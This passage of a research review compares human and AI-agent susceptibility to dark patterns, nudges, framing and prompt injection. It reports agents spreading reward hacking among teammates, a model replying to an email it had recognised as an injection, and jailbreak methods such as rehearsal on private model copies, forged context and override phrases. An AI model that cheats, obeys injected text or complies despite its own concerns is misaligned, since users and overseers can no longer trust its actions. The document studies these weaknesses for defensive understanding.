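Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, got a different result. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites, mostly shops, restaurants and travel companies, and had 29 people and five agents carry out ordinary tasks on them. Of the 29 people, 25 believed that the dark patterns came from the websites themselves. People fell for the dark patterns 32.5 per cent of the time and agents 31.7 to 37.6 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

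People and agents mostly had trouble with the same designs. When fees were hidden behind a link, 82 per cent of people and 85 to 92 per cent of agents missed them. Preselected options worked on 56 per cent of people and 63 to 87 per cent of agents. Guilt-inducing wording worked on only 15 per cent of people and 3 to 17 per cent of agents. Fake popularity fooled many agents in DECEPTICON, but in this study it worked on 9 per cent of people and 6 to 7 per cent of agents.

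The overall human rates in the two experiments are almost identical, so the disagreement is about the agents. GPT-5 was tested in both and fell for 70.8 per cent of the traps in the first but 31.7 per cent in the second, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The software around the model also differed, which may account for some of it.

The traps were also different. In SusBench, the claim of popularity came with an offer the user hadn't asked for, such as a free trial, next to a button marked "No, thanks". An agent could refuse the offer without affecting its task. In DECEPTICON, such claims often concerned a choice the agent had to make anyway. An agent that must buy one of two kettles needs some reason to prefer one, and popularity is a reason, though a poor one if the website has made it up. This difference would explain both results, but nobody has yet tested it by comparing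 the same claim on an unwanted offer and on a necessary choice.

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a human comparison group. They built four websites with 14 dark patterns and found that agents fell for a single pattern 41 per cent of the time on average. The agents that were best at their tasks were also the most vulnerable, as in DECEPTICON, and some patterns that failed alone worked in combination. In an example from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a user told an agent based on GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator. The agent misread a trick question, treating consent to personalised advertising as part of subscribing, and ticked that box as well.

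It would therefore be wrong to quote a single rate at which dark patterns fool AI agents. Published averages range from about a third to three quarters, depending on which traps the researchers chose, how the traps relate to the task, and which software runs the model.

### Newer models

Most of these agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) included some slightly newer models and found progress on some traps but not on others. The study used a simulated shop and gave each agent a general warning that websites may not be trustworthy. GPT-4o clicked a pop-up offering a 90 per cent discount in 53 per cent of the runs that reached it, while GPT-5.1 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked it in 62 per cent of runs, and in every run when a second model had tailored the message to the user's request.

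When the bill was changed, all five agents paid for items that nobody had ordered and paid totals 20 per cent higher than the sum of the listed prices. Giving GPT-5.1 an explicit rule to compare the total with the prices made no difference, although it noticed the overcharge more often when the total was 50 or 100 per cent too high. Shi and colleagues tested no people, so it is unknown how many human shoppers would have noticed the extra 20 per cent.

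*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2021 experiment on human shoppers with 3,600 AI agents. The more recent models it tests include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six grocery categories. Some agents found one product already selected, and others saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers alternated which product the nudge favoured, so that an agent unaffected by it would choose that product half the time, as agents did when there was no nudge.

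Reasoning at length weakened the effect of preselection but slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. Models kept the preselected product in 92 per cent of choices without reasoning and 86 per cent with it. They chose the product with the satisfaction label in 96 per cent of choices without reasoning and 98 per cent with it. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product in 84 per cent of choices without reasoning but in only 48 per cent with it, about as often as if it had not been preselected.

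According to Halimeh and colleagues, the agents responded to the nudges more than the people in the original experiment had. But following the label wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the user had asked the agent only to pick its preferred products, and other customers' satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one. The danger is that a dishonest shop can invent the label.

A game with a right answer makes mistakes easier to identify. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports an experiment in which players chose a basket of hidden prizes and could spend points to uncover individual prizes before deciding. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the figures for people and for the 14 models.

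- When the game preselected a basket, people accepted it about 88 per cent of the time, and several models 99 to 100 per cent.
- When it highlighted unhelpful information by making it cheaper to uncover, people used that information 57 per cent of the time, and most models 83 to 100 per cent.
- When it recommended a random basket early in the game, people took it 35 per cent of the time, and many models took it much more often.
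- When the random recommendation came late, people took it 25 per cent of the time, but some models only 7 to 13 per cent.

The models' choices shifted more than people's did with the timing and form of the cue, but as the last result shows, they sometimes shifted toward ignoring it. Newer reasoning models came closer to human levels in some configurations, at an estimated 30 to 100 times the cost of running standard models.

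Even these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 shows that developers can nearly eliminate a model's vulnerability to pop-ups, so rates for particular traps may soon be out of date.

### Traps that only one side can perceive

Some comparisons are unfair because only the person or only the agent can perceive the trick, as with the hidden text in Bargury's email. A person can't see white text on a white background, but an agent that reads the page's code can still read it.

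Shi and colleagues tested something similar with links that led to a different page from the one the agent needed. The screenshot looked normal, and only the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that the agents also received, showed the real destination. With the general warning, every agent followed the link in every run that reached it. A person looking at the page would probably have clicked as well, but the agents had the real destination in their input and didn't use it.

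How a model perceives a page can also change how well a trick works on it. SusBench tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two kinds of agent software. One gave it only screenshots, while the other also gave it the page's code and drew a box around each button. The model avoided 65.5 per cent of pop-up advertisements with screenshots alone and 93.1 per cent with the code and boxes. This is probably because some pop-ups had a very faint close button, which the box made easy to find.

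The order reversed for fake buttons that were really advertisements. The version with boxes avoided 46.7 per cent of them and the screenshot version 83.9 per cent. The boxes sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above the button. People, who saw the page much as the screenshot version did, avoided 86.2 per cent of the pop-ups and 60.0 per cent of the fake buttons. The samples were small, and none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons. Still, the same model can appear more or less gullible than people depending on what its software shows it.

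Giving an agent more information can make it easier to deceive. Ersoy and colleagues found that most of their agents fell for more traps when they could see the page as well as read its code. In DECEPTICON, GLM-4.5V fell for 65.0 per cent of traps with screenshots and 45.0 per cent with only the accessibility tree. Some dark patterns work through colour and layout, which an agent without vision can't see.

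Sellers could exploit these differences. Frey and Ethayarajh, in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use the term "mecha-nudging" for subtle changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They developed a way to measure such changes and applied it to more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. However, changes aimed at AI can also affect people. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), as summarised on the project website for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026), researchers used an AI model to edit pictures so that vision-language models would prefer them, and the edits worked on people too. This resembles the transfer of image perturbations from networks to people, except that these edits were meant to look natural, not to go unnoticed.

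### Framing, anchoring and flattery

Many dark patterns exploit habits of judgement that psychologists described long before the web. In the framing effect, people respond differently to the same facts depending on how somebody presents them. In anchoring, people's estimates move towards the first figure or verdict they hear. In a classic experiment, people who had seen the random number 65 guessed that African countries made up 45 per cent of the United Nations, while those who had seen 10 guessed 25 per cent.

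Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, looked for these habits in eight language models that check computer code for security flaws. They kept the code the same and changed only the text that came with it. An introduction might attribute the code to a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior, ask the model to confirm that the code met security standards or to look for threats, or mention an earlier scan that had found the code safe or vulnerable.

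Write *f*(*C*, *S*) = 1 when a model calls the code *S* vulnerable in the context *C*, with *C*⁺ for a reassuring context and *C*⁻ for an alarming one. The model is susceptible if, over many pieces of code,

Pr[*f*(*C*⁺, *S*) = 1] − Pr[*f*(*C*⁻, *S*) = 1] ≠ 0

If a model flags 40 of 100 programs after a reassuring introduction and 70 of the same 100 after an alarming one, the difference is 0.3, regardless of direction. All eight models were susceptible. The average effect was 33.2 per cent for framing, 23.5 per cent for anchoring on an earlier scan and 18.4 per cent for the author's reputation. Most models moved in the expected direction, but some moved the opposite way for reputation and earlier scans.

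Some of this is defensible. A senior engineer's code probably does contain fewer flaws, and an earlier scan is evidence. A request to hunt for threats may also justify raising the alarm sooner. But the context didn't help the models find flaws. Alarming context increased correct and false alarms by nearly the same amount, and models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. Attackers could exploit this without giving the model any instructions. Shahriar and colleagues suppressed up to 97 per cent of a model's previous warnings by forging the code author's details and an earlier scan report.

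Unlike that experiment, a 2025 study of moral decisions by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder included a human group. In dilemmas where a person could act or do nothing, both people and models favoured doing nothing, but the models' preference was stronger. Most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice.

Social pressure also works on language models. Lennart Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that classic principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, make a language model more likely to comply with requests it should refuse. Halimeh and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on human feedback tend to adopt a user's stated opinions, which is known as sycophancy, and that larger models do so more. They also cite evidence that models side with a majority that is plainly wrong.

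### When a teammate cheats

Psychologists say people conform for two reasons: they want approval, and they treat what others do as information about what is correct or allowed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid describes experiments that help to test whether AI agents conform in a similar way. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

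So far this looks like an exaggerated form of human conformity. An accepted cheat is good evidence that cheating is allowed, or at least that it works. When the teammate's cheat was rejected, the agents had evidence of the opposite, but Vaid found that this did little to stop them from cheating. People tend to be more sensitive to such outcomes. In an experiment Albert Bandura published in 1965, children who saw an adult punished for attacking a doll imitated the adult less than children who saw no punishment.

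The parallel with human conformity is therefore only partial. The agents may have learned the method from the example and paid little attention to how others received it. They did more than copy a particular answer, because they also used the method on new tasks. A sharper test would show people and agents the same cheat with the same response from a supervisor. If acceptance and rejection changed people's behaviour but not the agents', the cheating would have different causes in the two groups.

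### Why might machines share the weakness?

The similarity could come from the text models are trained on. Human writing is full of appeals to bestsellers, expert opinions and last chances, along with people's reactions to them, and a model that learns to continue such text may learn the reactions too. If so, the tricks that work best on people should also work best on models. This was mostly true in SusBench but not in DECEPTICON, which tested six types of trap. The ranking of those types by how often they caught people has a correlation of only 0.14 with the ranking for the average agent, where 1 would mean the same order. Six types are too few for a firm conclusion, but that experiment doesn't support the explanation.

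Developers also train models on human ratings to make them helpful and agreeable, and this agreeableness could extend from users to any confidently written text. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the moral biases. Their finding is evidence against imitation of human text as the only cause, at least for the bias towards answering "no", which people don't share. But the training also teaches models more than pleasing users, including caution, which may better explain advice to do nothing.

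A simpler possibility is that agents follow the instructions on a page. Cuvin and colleagues favour this explanation for obstruction and social proof. It fits pop-ups with orders such as "click here", and it would mean these traps are related to prompt injection. It doesn't fit the groceries, where neither the preselected product nor the satisfaction label contained an instruction. It also doesn't fit the inflated bills, where the agents followed no instruction and went ahead with the purchase without checking the total.

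People do something similar for a different reason. Participants in SusBench said that they dealt with pop-ups by reflex and hardly read them. Years of web use have taught them to close whatever appears, which saves effort and usually works. Halimeh and colleagues point out that agents depend on defaults in the same way, but without the limits on effort that psychologists use to explain this in people. An agent that answers without reasoning may be limited in another way, since it has no chance to work out its own preference. This would explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash was no longer swayed by the preselected groceries when it reasoned at length.

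A modified version of the grocery experiment could help to separate these explanations. The researchers would need a model both before and after its chatbot training, and could present the choices as plain text, because a model without that training would struggle to operate a browser. They could then vary the message beside one product. It might report that most customers chose the product, order the reader to choose it without giving a reason, or report the customers' choice to an agent whose user has said that popular brands are a waste of money. The explanations make different predictions:

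- If the weakness comes from human text, the untrained model should already favour the popular product, and a bare order should have much less effect, as it would on a shopper.
- If it comes from training to please, the effect should be weak before that training and strong after it, and the user's dislike of popular brands should cancel it.
- If agents simply follow instructions on the page, the bare order should work at least as well as the report about customers, and the report should have little effect of its own.

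The results might well be mixed. A model could learn about bestsellers from text, become more deferential through training, and obey pop-ups for some other reason. Its failure to add up a bill might have nothing to do with persuasion.

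## What protects people from deception, and do models lack it?

In the two large dark-pattern experiments, people avoided about two-thirds of the traps, although nobody had warned them. Psychologists disagree about what protects people from deception in general. Some think people keep checking what others tell them. Others think people check very little and mostly come to no harm because most of what they hear is true. The disagreement matters for language models because a developer might be able to train a model to check what it reads, but can't control whether what it reads online is true.

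### Believing by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks that people check very little for deception. *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) proposes that people presume honesty, and that the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive. In *When to believe lies*, Levine tests this on the reader by mentioning a book he wrote, then pointing out that hardly anyone will have wondered whether he really wrote it.

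People are also bad at spotting lies when they try. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether others were lying. On average, the participants judged 54 per cent of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

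Believing by default can be sensible when lies are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 statements a person hears are lies. Someone who believes all 100 is right 95 times. Someone who judges each statement as well as the people in these experiments did will accept about 58 of the 95 true statements and catch about 2 of the 5 lies, and so be right about 60 times. Of the roughly 39 statements this person rejects, about 37 will be true.

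However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A clerk who believes one false refund claim may lose the shop more money than a clerk who doubts a dozen honest ones, and a liar can choose to lie when being believed would do the most harm.

### Checking speakers and messages

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from this danger in *Epistemic Vigilance*. A speaker's interests rarely coincide exactly with a listener's. If listening regularly left people worse off, they would have stopped doing it. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people must have ways of checking speakers and messages, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowd. People stroll without fear of collisions, but they watch where others are going, usually without noticing that they do, and watch more closely when somebody lurches towards them. This vigilance lets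 people trust others without trusting them blindly.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote that paper, applies the same reasoning to evolution in a 2024 interview, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another and so little use for such signals. If our ancestors resembled them, people started out distrusting what others told them and could safely trust more of it because they learned to check, rather than starting out gullible and growing more sceptical.

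An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show that people believe a statement before they check it. Participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. When the experimenters distracted them as that word appeared, participants tended to remember false sentences as true. But Sperber and colleagues point out that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would matter if they were false, such as a claim that a certain man is a good father, participants did not automatically accept them. People may make the effort to check only claims that could affect them.

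Children also check what they are told, and by the age of two they often contradict statements they believe to be false. Three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been kind and accurate, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give false information.

Mercier (2017) reviewed the evidence that whole populations are gullible and found it much weaker than is commonly thought. One reason, he says in the interview, is that people profess many absurd beliefs without acting on them. An employee who has really seen the boss shredding incriminating documents will probably keep quiet out of fear or contact a journalist in secret, whereas many conspiracy theorists announce the plot to anyone who will listen. Mercier also notes that a few per cent of people firmly oppose vaccination in nearly every country, but the stories used to justify their opposition vary from place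 to place. He infers that the opposition comes from a natural unease about putting something related to a disease into a healthy child, not from the stories. Even if he is right, the refusals can still do harm.

Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, agrees that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks the truth. People judge a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second. Sperber and colleagues treat this as evidence that people look for signs of trustworthiness, but it is not evidence that those judgments are accurate. The 54 per cent average suggests that they often aren't. People can be wary of the wrong person, which benefits a well-dressed con artist.

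### What the laboratory leaves out

Levine's view and Mercier's are compatible if people catch lies mainly with information from outside the conversation. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) describes a 2002 experiment in which Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had detected a lie in the past. The students had typically found out long afterwards, from another person, physical evidence or a confession, or because the story contradicted something they knew. Most laboratory experiments exclude all of this, because participants must judge a stranger's statement immediately.

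Sánchez and Masip's own results are more mixed. They asked 70 students how lies can be detected, and then how the students had detected lies themselves. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, the share who mentioned outside information rose from 19 per cent in the first answer to 73 per cent in the second. But 81 per cent still mentioned signs in the liar's behaviour or speech, more than the researchers had expected from earlier studies. Some students may have exaggerated in hindsight what they had noticed.

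Levine may be right about the moment when somebody hears a lie, and Mercier about how people choose their sources and respond when a story stops making sense. They still disagree about whether people check constantly at a low level or only when something prompts them to. Sperber and colleagues ask how anyone could notice such a prompt without already being vigilant. The difference may be hard to observe from outside. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival account, in which people adapt their judgements to whatever information is available, and find that the two predict much the same behaviour.

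On either view, much of what protects people from deception is outside their heads, including other people's reports, written records, and the chance to change their minds later.

### Refusing an argument one cannot answer

People sometimes protect themselves by ignoring an argument that seems good. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls this *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* in an essay reposted in 2019. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, the books seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He later read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that feeling convinced was worthless as evidence in this field, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

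The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

odds after the argument = odds before × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

The two probabilities are the chances that a case will sound convincing if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose the odds that a theory is true start at 1 to 99. If nine in ten true theories and three in ten false ones sound convincing, a convincing case triples the odds to 3 to 99. If nine in ten false theories also sound convincing, the fraction is 1 and a convincing case leaves the odds at 1 to 99.

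This is consistent with Mercier's observation that good arguments usually change people's minds. Many of the experiments behind that observation used small logical or mathematical problems, where anyone can follow the proof and a bad argument is easy to expose. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes a more general tendency to favour one's own beliefs over what others say, which either trust in the speaker or a good argument can overcome. Alexander in effect gives up on argument in unfamiliar fields and relies on trust. He admits that people who did this everywhere would never discover that a basic, unquestioned belief was wrong.

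A refund clerk can do the same without any theory, by telling the caller that the story sounds right but the refund has to wait for the supervisor. An AI agent would do the equivalent by treating "I can find nothing wrong with this request" and "I should carry out this request" as different conclusions.

### Two accounts of what models lack

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compare language models with fast-food workers. They imagine a driver who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, and they attribute this to three layers of defence.

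- Instincts about tone, motive and risk make people especially careful about losses that they can't undo.
- Social learning teaches people whom to trust. They remember who helped them and who cheated them, and feelings such as gratitude and anger lead them to return the treatment.
- Institutions supply training, approvals and a manager to ask.

People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex. When something feels wrong, they stop acting automatically and look again, while a model usually continues. A worker might say, "I don't know, let me ask my boss," but developers have trained models to give an answer and to please whoever is asking.

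Schneier and Raghavan attribute models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to choices in training, and the missing reflex to poor engineering. But they think resisting prompt injection will require fundamental advances in AI science, because trusted commands and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel. They admit that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models. For now, they suggest that a drive-through use a model that is trained narrowly on food orders and that passes anything else to a manager.

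The philosopher Raphaël Millière attributes the difference to how people and models handle conflicting rules. His paper *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) is mainly about jailbreaks. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness.

People constantly face conflicts between duties. Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that carries some weight and what one ought to do after weighing everything. Someone who has promised to meet a friend but could prevent a serious accident on the way has two duties of the first kind. Thinking about them shows that preventing the accident matters more. People often skip this thinking and follow a habit or a feeling, but they can stop and think.

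Millière argues that the usual training gives a model no comparable protection. It rewards good answers to particular kinds of request, which creates a collection of dispositions. When an unfamiliar request activates two conflicting dispositions, its wording determines which is stronger, and the model follows that one. He calls such training shallow, citing evidence that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and that further training on a few harmful examples can restore the unwanted behaviour.

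Millière argues that jailbreaks also work with plausible cover stories, and that a model asked directly whether an absurd story is likely will usually answer that it isn't. The problem is therefore not simply a failure to recognize absurd stories, because the model can recognize them but doesn't use that knowledge when deciding how to respond.

### People under pressure

The human defences that both accounts describe sometimes fail badly. Schneier and Raghavan mention a caller who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers over long conversations to strip-search their employees. About 70 such calls are known, in some 30 American states.

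The managers had every defence on Schneier and Raghavan's list. The caller's requests must have felt wrong to many of them and broke ordinary norms, and the managers had superiors to consult. But the caller posed as an institution and exploited their habit of deferring to institutions. They also had time to deliberate, contrary to what Millière's account might suggest, since one call lasted more than three hours. Hours of private thought did not expose the deception in that call, which was made to a restaurant in Kentucky in 2004. It was exposed after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then rang the store manager, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and learned that the store manager had been asleep.

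These cases show that people can fail in this way, but they can't show how often, because nobody knows how many managers hung up.

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram measured how often people obeyed instructions to hurt someone under different conditions. He told volunteers to punish a man's wrong answers with increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the first published version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. About one in five did so when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, and 4 of 40 did when two supposed fellow volunteers refused to go on.

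Later researchers have questioned whether Milgram's volunteers obeyed blindly. Gina Perry and colleagues found in his archives that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers continued because they believed they were helping science. In a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody continued after the experimenter gave the one outright order, telling them they had no other choice.

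If this criticism is right, even a respected authority gets little from people just by giving orders, and must give them a purpose they accept. Models can fail in the opposite way. GPT-5.4 resisted He and colleagues' simulated cons but often gave in once the con artist added bare override text.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Millière's account suggests the obvious remedy of making models deliberate. Reasoning models already do something like this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more or fewer steps.

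*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on 60 forbidden requests, each combined with 35 known jailbreaks. It scored only the worst tenth of the answers to each request. A model that refused 31 of the 35 versions and complied fully with the other four would therefore score about zero on that request, despite resisting 89 per cent of the attacks. Even by this harsh measure, resistance rose almost steadily as the models reasoned for longer.

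*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports similar results for models that anyone can download. Longer reasoning generally made them better at ignoring injected instructions and at keeping confidential instructions secret. On the second task, QwQ-32B's resistance rose from around 60 to 80 per cent as its reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests. According to the paper, the benefit also depends on attackers being unable to see the reasoning. If they can see it, longer reasoning makes the model less secure, because there are more places for something harmful to appear.

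Millière found this weakness in DeepSeek's model R1. R1 sometimes refused a request in its final answer after setting out the forbidden content in its reasoning. At other times, it mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning but complied anyway. Millière concludes that such reasoning only imitates deliberation, which would have to detect the conflict between norms, judge how much each one matters in the situation, resolve the conflict in a principled way, and then control what the model does.

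The evidence is least consistent on whether a model's reasoning influences its answer. The concerns in R1's reasoning seemed to have little effect on its answers, but Ye and colleagues found that planted text in the style of a model's own reasoning could make models comply with requests they should refuse. So reasoning can influence the answer, and it may do so more easily when it favours what the user wants, since training already pushes the model that way. However, the two findings come from different experiments, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

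Millière has more hope for a method that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. With o1, it reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. Better weighing should reduce both, whereas more caution alone would not. But o1 still failed against 28 per cent of attacks in a test with the most effective jailbreaks. In an open competition, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way.

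Evidence from 2026 suggests that longer reasoning does not protect a model from false information it cannot check. In Halimeh and colleagues' grocery experiment, longer reasoning reduced the influence of preselection but not of the satisfaction label. An agent can work out that preselection is no reason to buy something, but it cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a shop invented its satisfaction figures. Similarly, an assistant that believes a forged message came from its user will reason as if the user had given permission. Longer reasoning can even give a trick more chances to work, as with the dark patterns that Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for more often when it thought for longer.

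People have the same limit. Even if the managers in the hoaxes had thought carefully about a citizen's duty to the police, they would not have learned that the caller was an impostor.

### "Far more gullible than people"

In January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan called the models of the time "far more gullible than people" and wrote that flattery, groupthink and false urgency, which wouldn't fool a third-grader, regularly worked on them. They gave examples but no measurements. One example was a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water.

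The claim was already too general when they made it. It fits the agents in DECEPTICON but not those in SusBench, which did about as well as people. It also doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available and resisted nearly every hijacking attempt in the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. It would be unfair to call that model gullible when people fall for so many dark patterns, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

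Progress since then has been uneven. Models from 2026 still responded more strongly than people to product nudges, and override text still made GPT-6 much easier to con. The cash-drawer example is an override, not a story, so it still describes a real weakness. Whether people or models are more easily fooled by lies, false popularity and hidden fees depends on the model and the trick.

### Where the missing protections come from

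Architecture accounts for less of the difference between people and models than the cash-drawer example suggests. Neither people nor models have the hard boundary between commands and data that protects a database. People rely instead on keeping track of where information came from. Models that all lack this boundary still differ widely in how often attackers hijack them. Its absence helps explain why no model is immune, but the large differences in safety between models probably come mostly from training.

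It also seems possible to give models the interruption reflex through training and engineering, as Schneier and Raghavan suggest. Even Llama 3.3 could flag most injections when instructed to. But detecting an attack only helps if the model then stops, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an email as an injection and called it an attack, but replied anyway. Mercier's conspiracy theorists also show a gap between words and actions, but theirs limits the damage because they often don't act on their false beliefs.

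Other protections are missing because of how companies deploy models. An email assistant that starts each task afresh can't remember that a sender lied last week, so it doesn't benefit from the social learning that Schneier and Raghavan describe. If it doesn't notice a deception during the task, it won't learn of it later from a bank statement. It also often has nobody to ask. These gaps aren't inherent to language models, since a company can give an agent a record of past dealings and a way to reach the department head.

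People do badly under the same conditions. Participants in the lie-detection experiments also had to judge strangers immediately, from their words and manner alone, and did little better than guessing. Meta's two email filters did about as badly at recognising false claims of authority. The materials were too different to show that people and filters are equally good, but neither did well with the message alone.

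Giving a model colleagues that help it resist deception is harder than giving it a memory. In Milgram's experiment and in the Kentucky restaurant, it helped when another person refused. Among the AI agents in Sumer Vaid's experiments, however, teammates mostly spread cheating. Copies of one model are also likely to misread the same forged message in the same way. A second model is therefore a useful check only if it tends to refuse when the first one doesn't.

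## How much depends on what the attacker can do to the target?

An attacker who wants to fool a language model can often practise first. If the developer has released the model for download, the attacker can run a private copy, try thousands of messages on it and send only the best one to the victim's assistant. A con artist can't practise on a copy of the person they want to deceive. Yet comparisons of people and models often test the model with an attack found through a long search and the person with a single attempt. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from what attackers can do to their targets rather than from the targets' judgement.

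### What rehearsal is worth

Attackers can have advantages over a model that nobody has over a person:

- They can copy the model and work on it in private, where nobody notices the failures.
- They can calculate which change to the input would help most.
- They can start again after a failure, because the model doesn't remember the last attempt.
- They can reuse a success, because a message that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

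Few attackers have all of these. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes three levels of access. A black-box attacker has only general knowledge of how the target works. A grey-box attacker can also feed it inputs and see its outputs, and a white-box attacker has its adjustable numbers and source code. An attacker has at best grey-box access to a person, and every test takes time and may arouse suspicion.

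The calculation is probably the hardest advantage to replace. With white-box access, a computer can work out the effect of every pixel on the score for "cat" at once, using roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. Without it, the attacker might have to change the values one by one. For a photograph with 150,528 values, at one second per test, a person would need about 42 hours of testing before the first small step. A person also says only "cat" or "dog", whereas a network gives a score to many decimal places. If changing one value raised a person's chance of saying "cat" from 50 to 51 per cent, an experimenter would need about 20,000 answers to each version to be reasonably sure of the difference. In *Beyond Laurel/Yanny*, Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant (2021) therefore rule out "gradient descent", the step-by-step use of such calculations, on human subjects and suggest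 building a model of human perception and searching that instead.

Rehearsal can make a large difference even when the target stays the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails hardly ever got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply at first, but they nearly always did after a second model had revised them in response to each failure. Judged by the first result alone, the assistant would have seemed very hard to fool.

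### A small chance, many times over

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that works once in a thousand tries has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. A clerk would stop taking the attacker's calls long before the thousandth. A model that starts each conversation afresh retains no memory of earlier attempts, so the attacker can keep trying unless the company running the model keeps a record and blocks them.

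A con artist can get much the same effect by trying one deception on many people instead of many deceptions on one person. Suppose that each of 100 employees has an independent 3 per cent chance of falling for a fraudulent email. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the attacker needs only one password to get into the firm's network, the attack will probably succeed even though each employee is unlikely to be fooled.

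The resemblance ends when the attacker wants more than one success. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 different people, each with a 3 per cent chance of being deceived, it will deceive about 30 of them, and almost always between 15 and 45. If the targets are instead 1,000 copies of one model that always respond identically, the average is still 30, but there is a 97 per cent chance that the email deceives none of them and a 3 per cent chance that it deceives all of them. An attacker with a private copy of the model can test emails on it first, discard those that fail, and send one that works on all 1,000.

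Real copies are less uniform than this. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and each copy has different instructions and a different inbox, so a successful email might work on most copies or on only some. People's failures aren't fully independent either. Almost everyone sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, and one person who spots a fraud can warn the rest of the office. Identical copies also help the defender, because a developer can correct every copy at once by correcting the model.

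### What developers report

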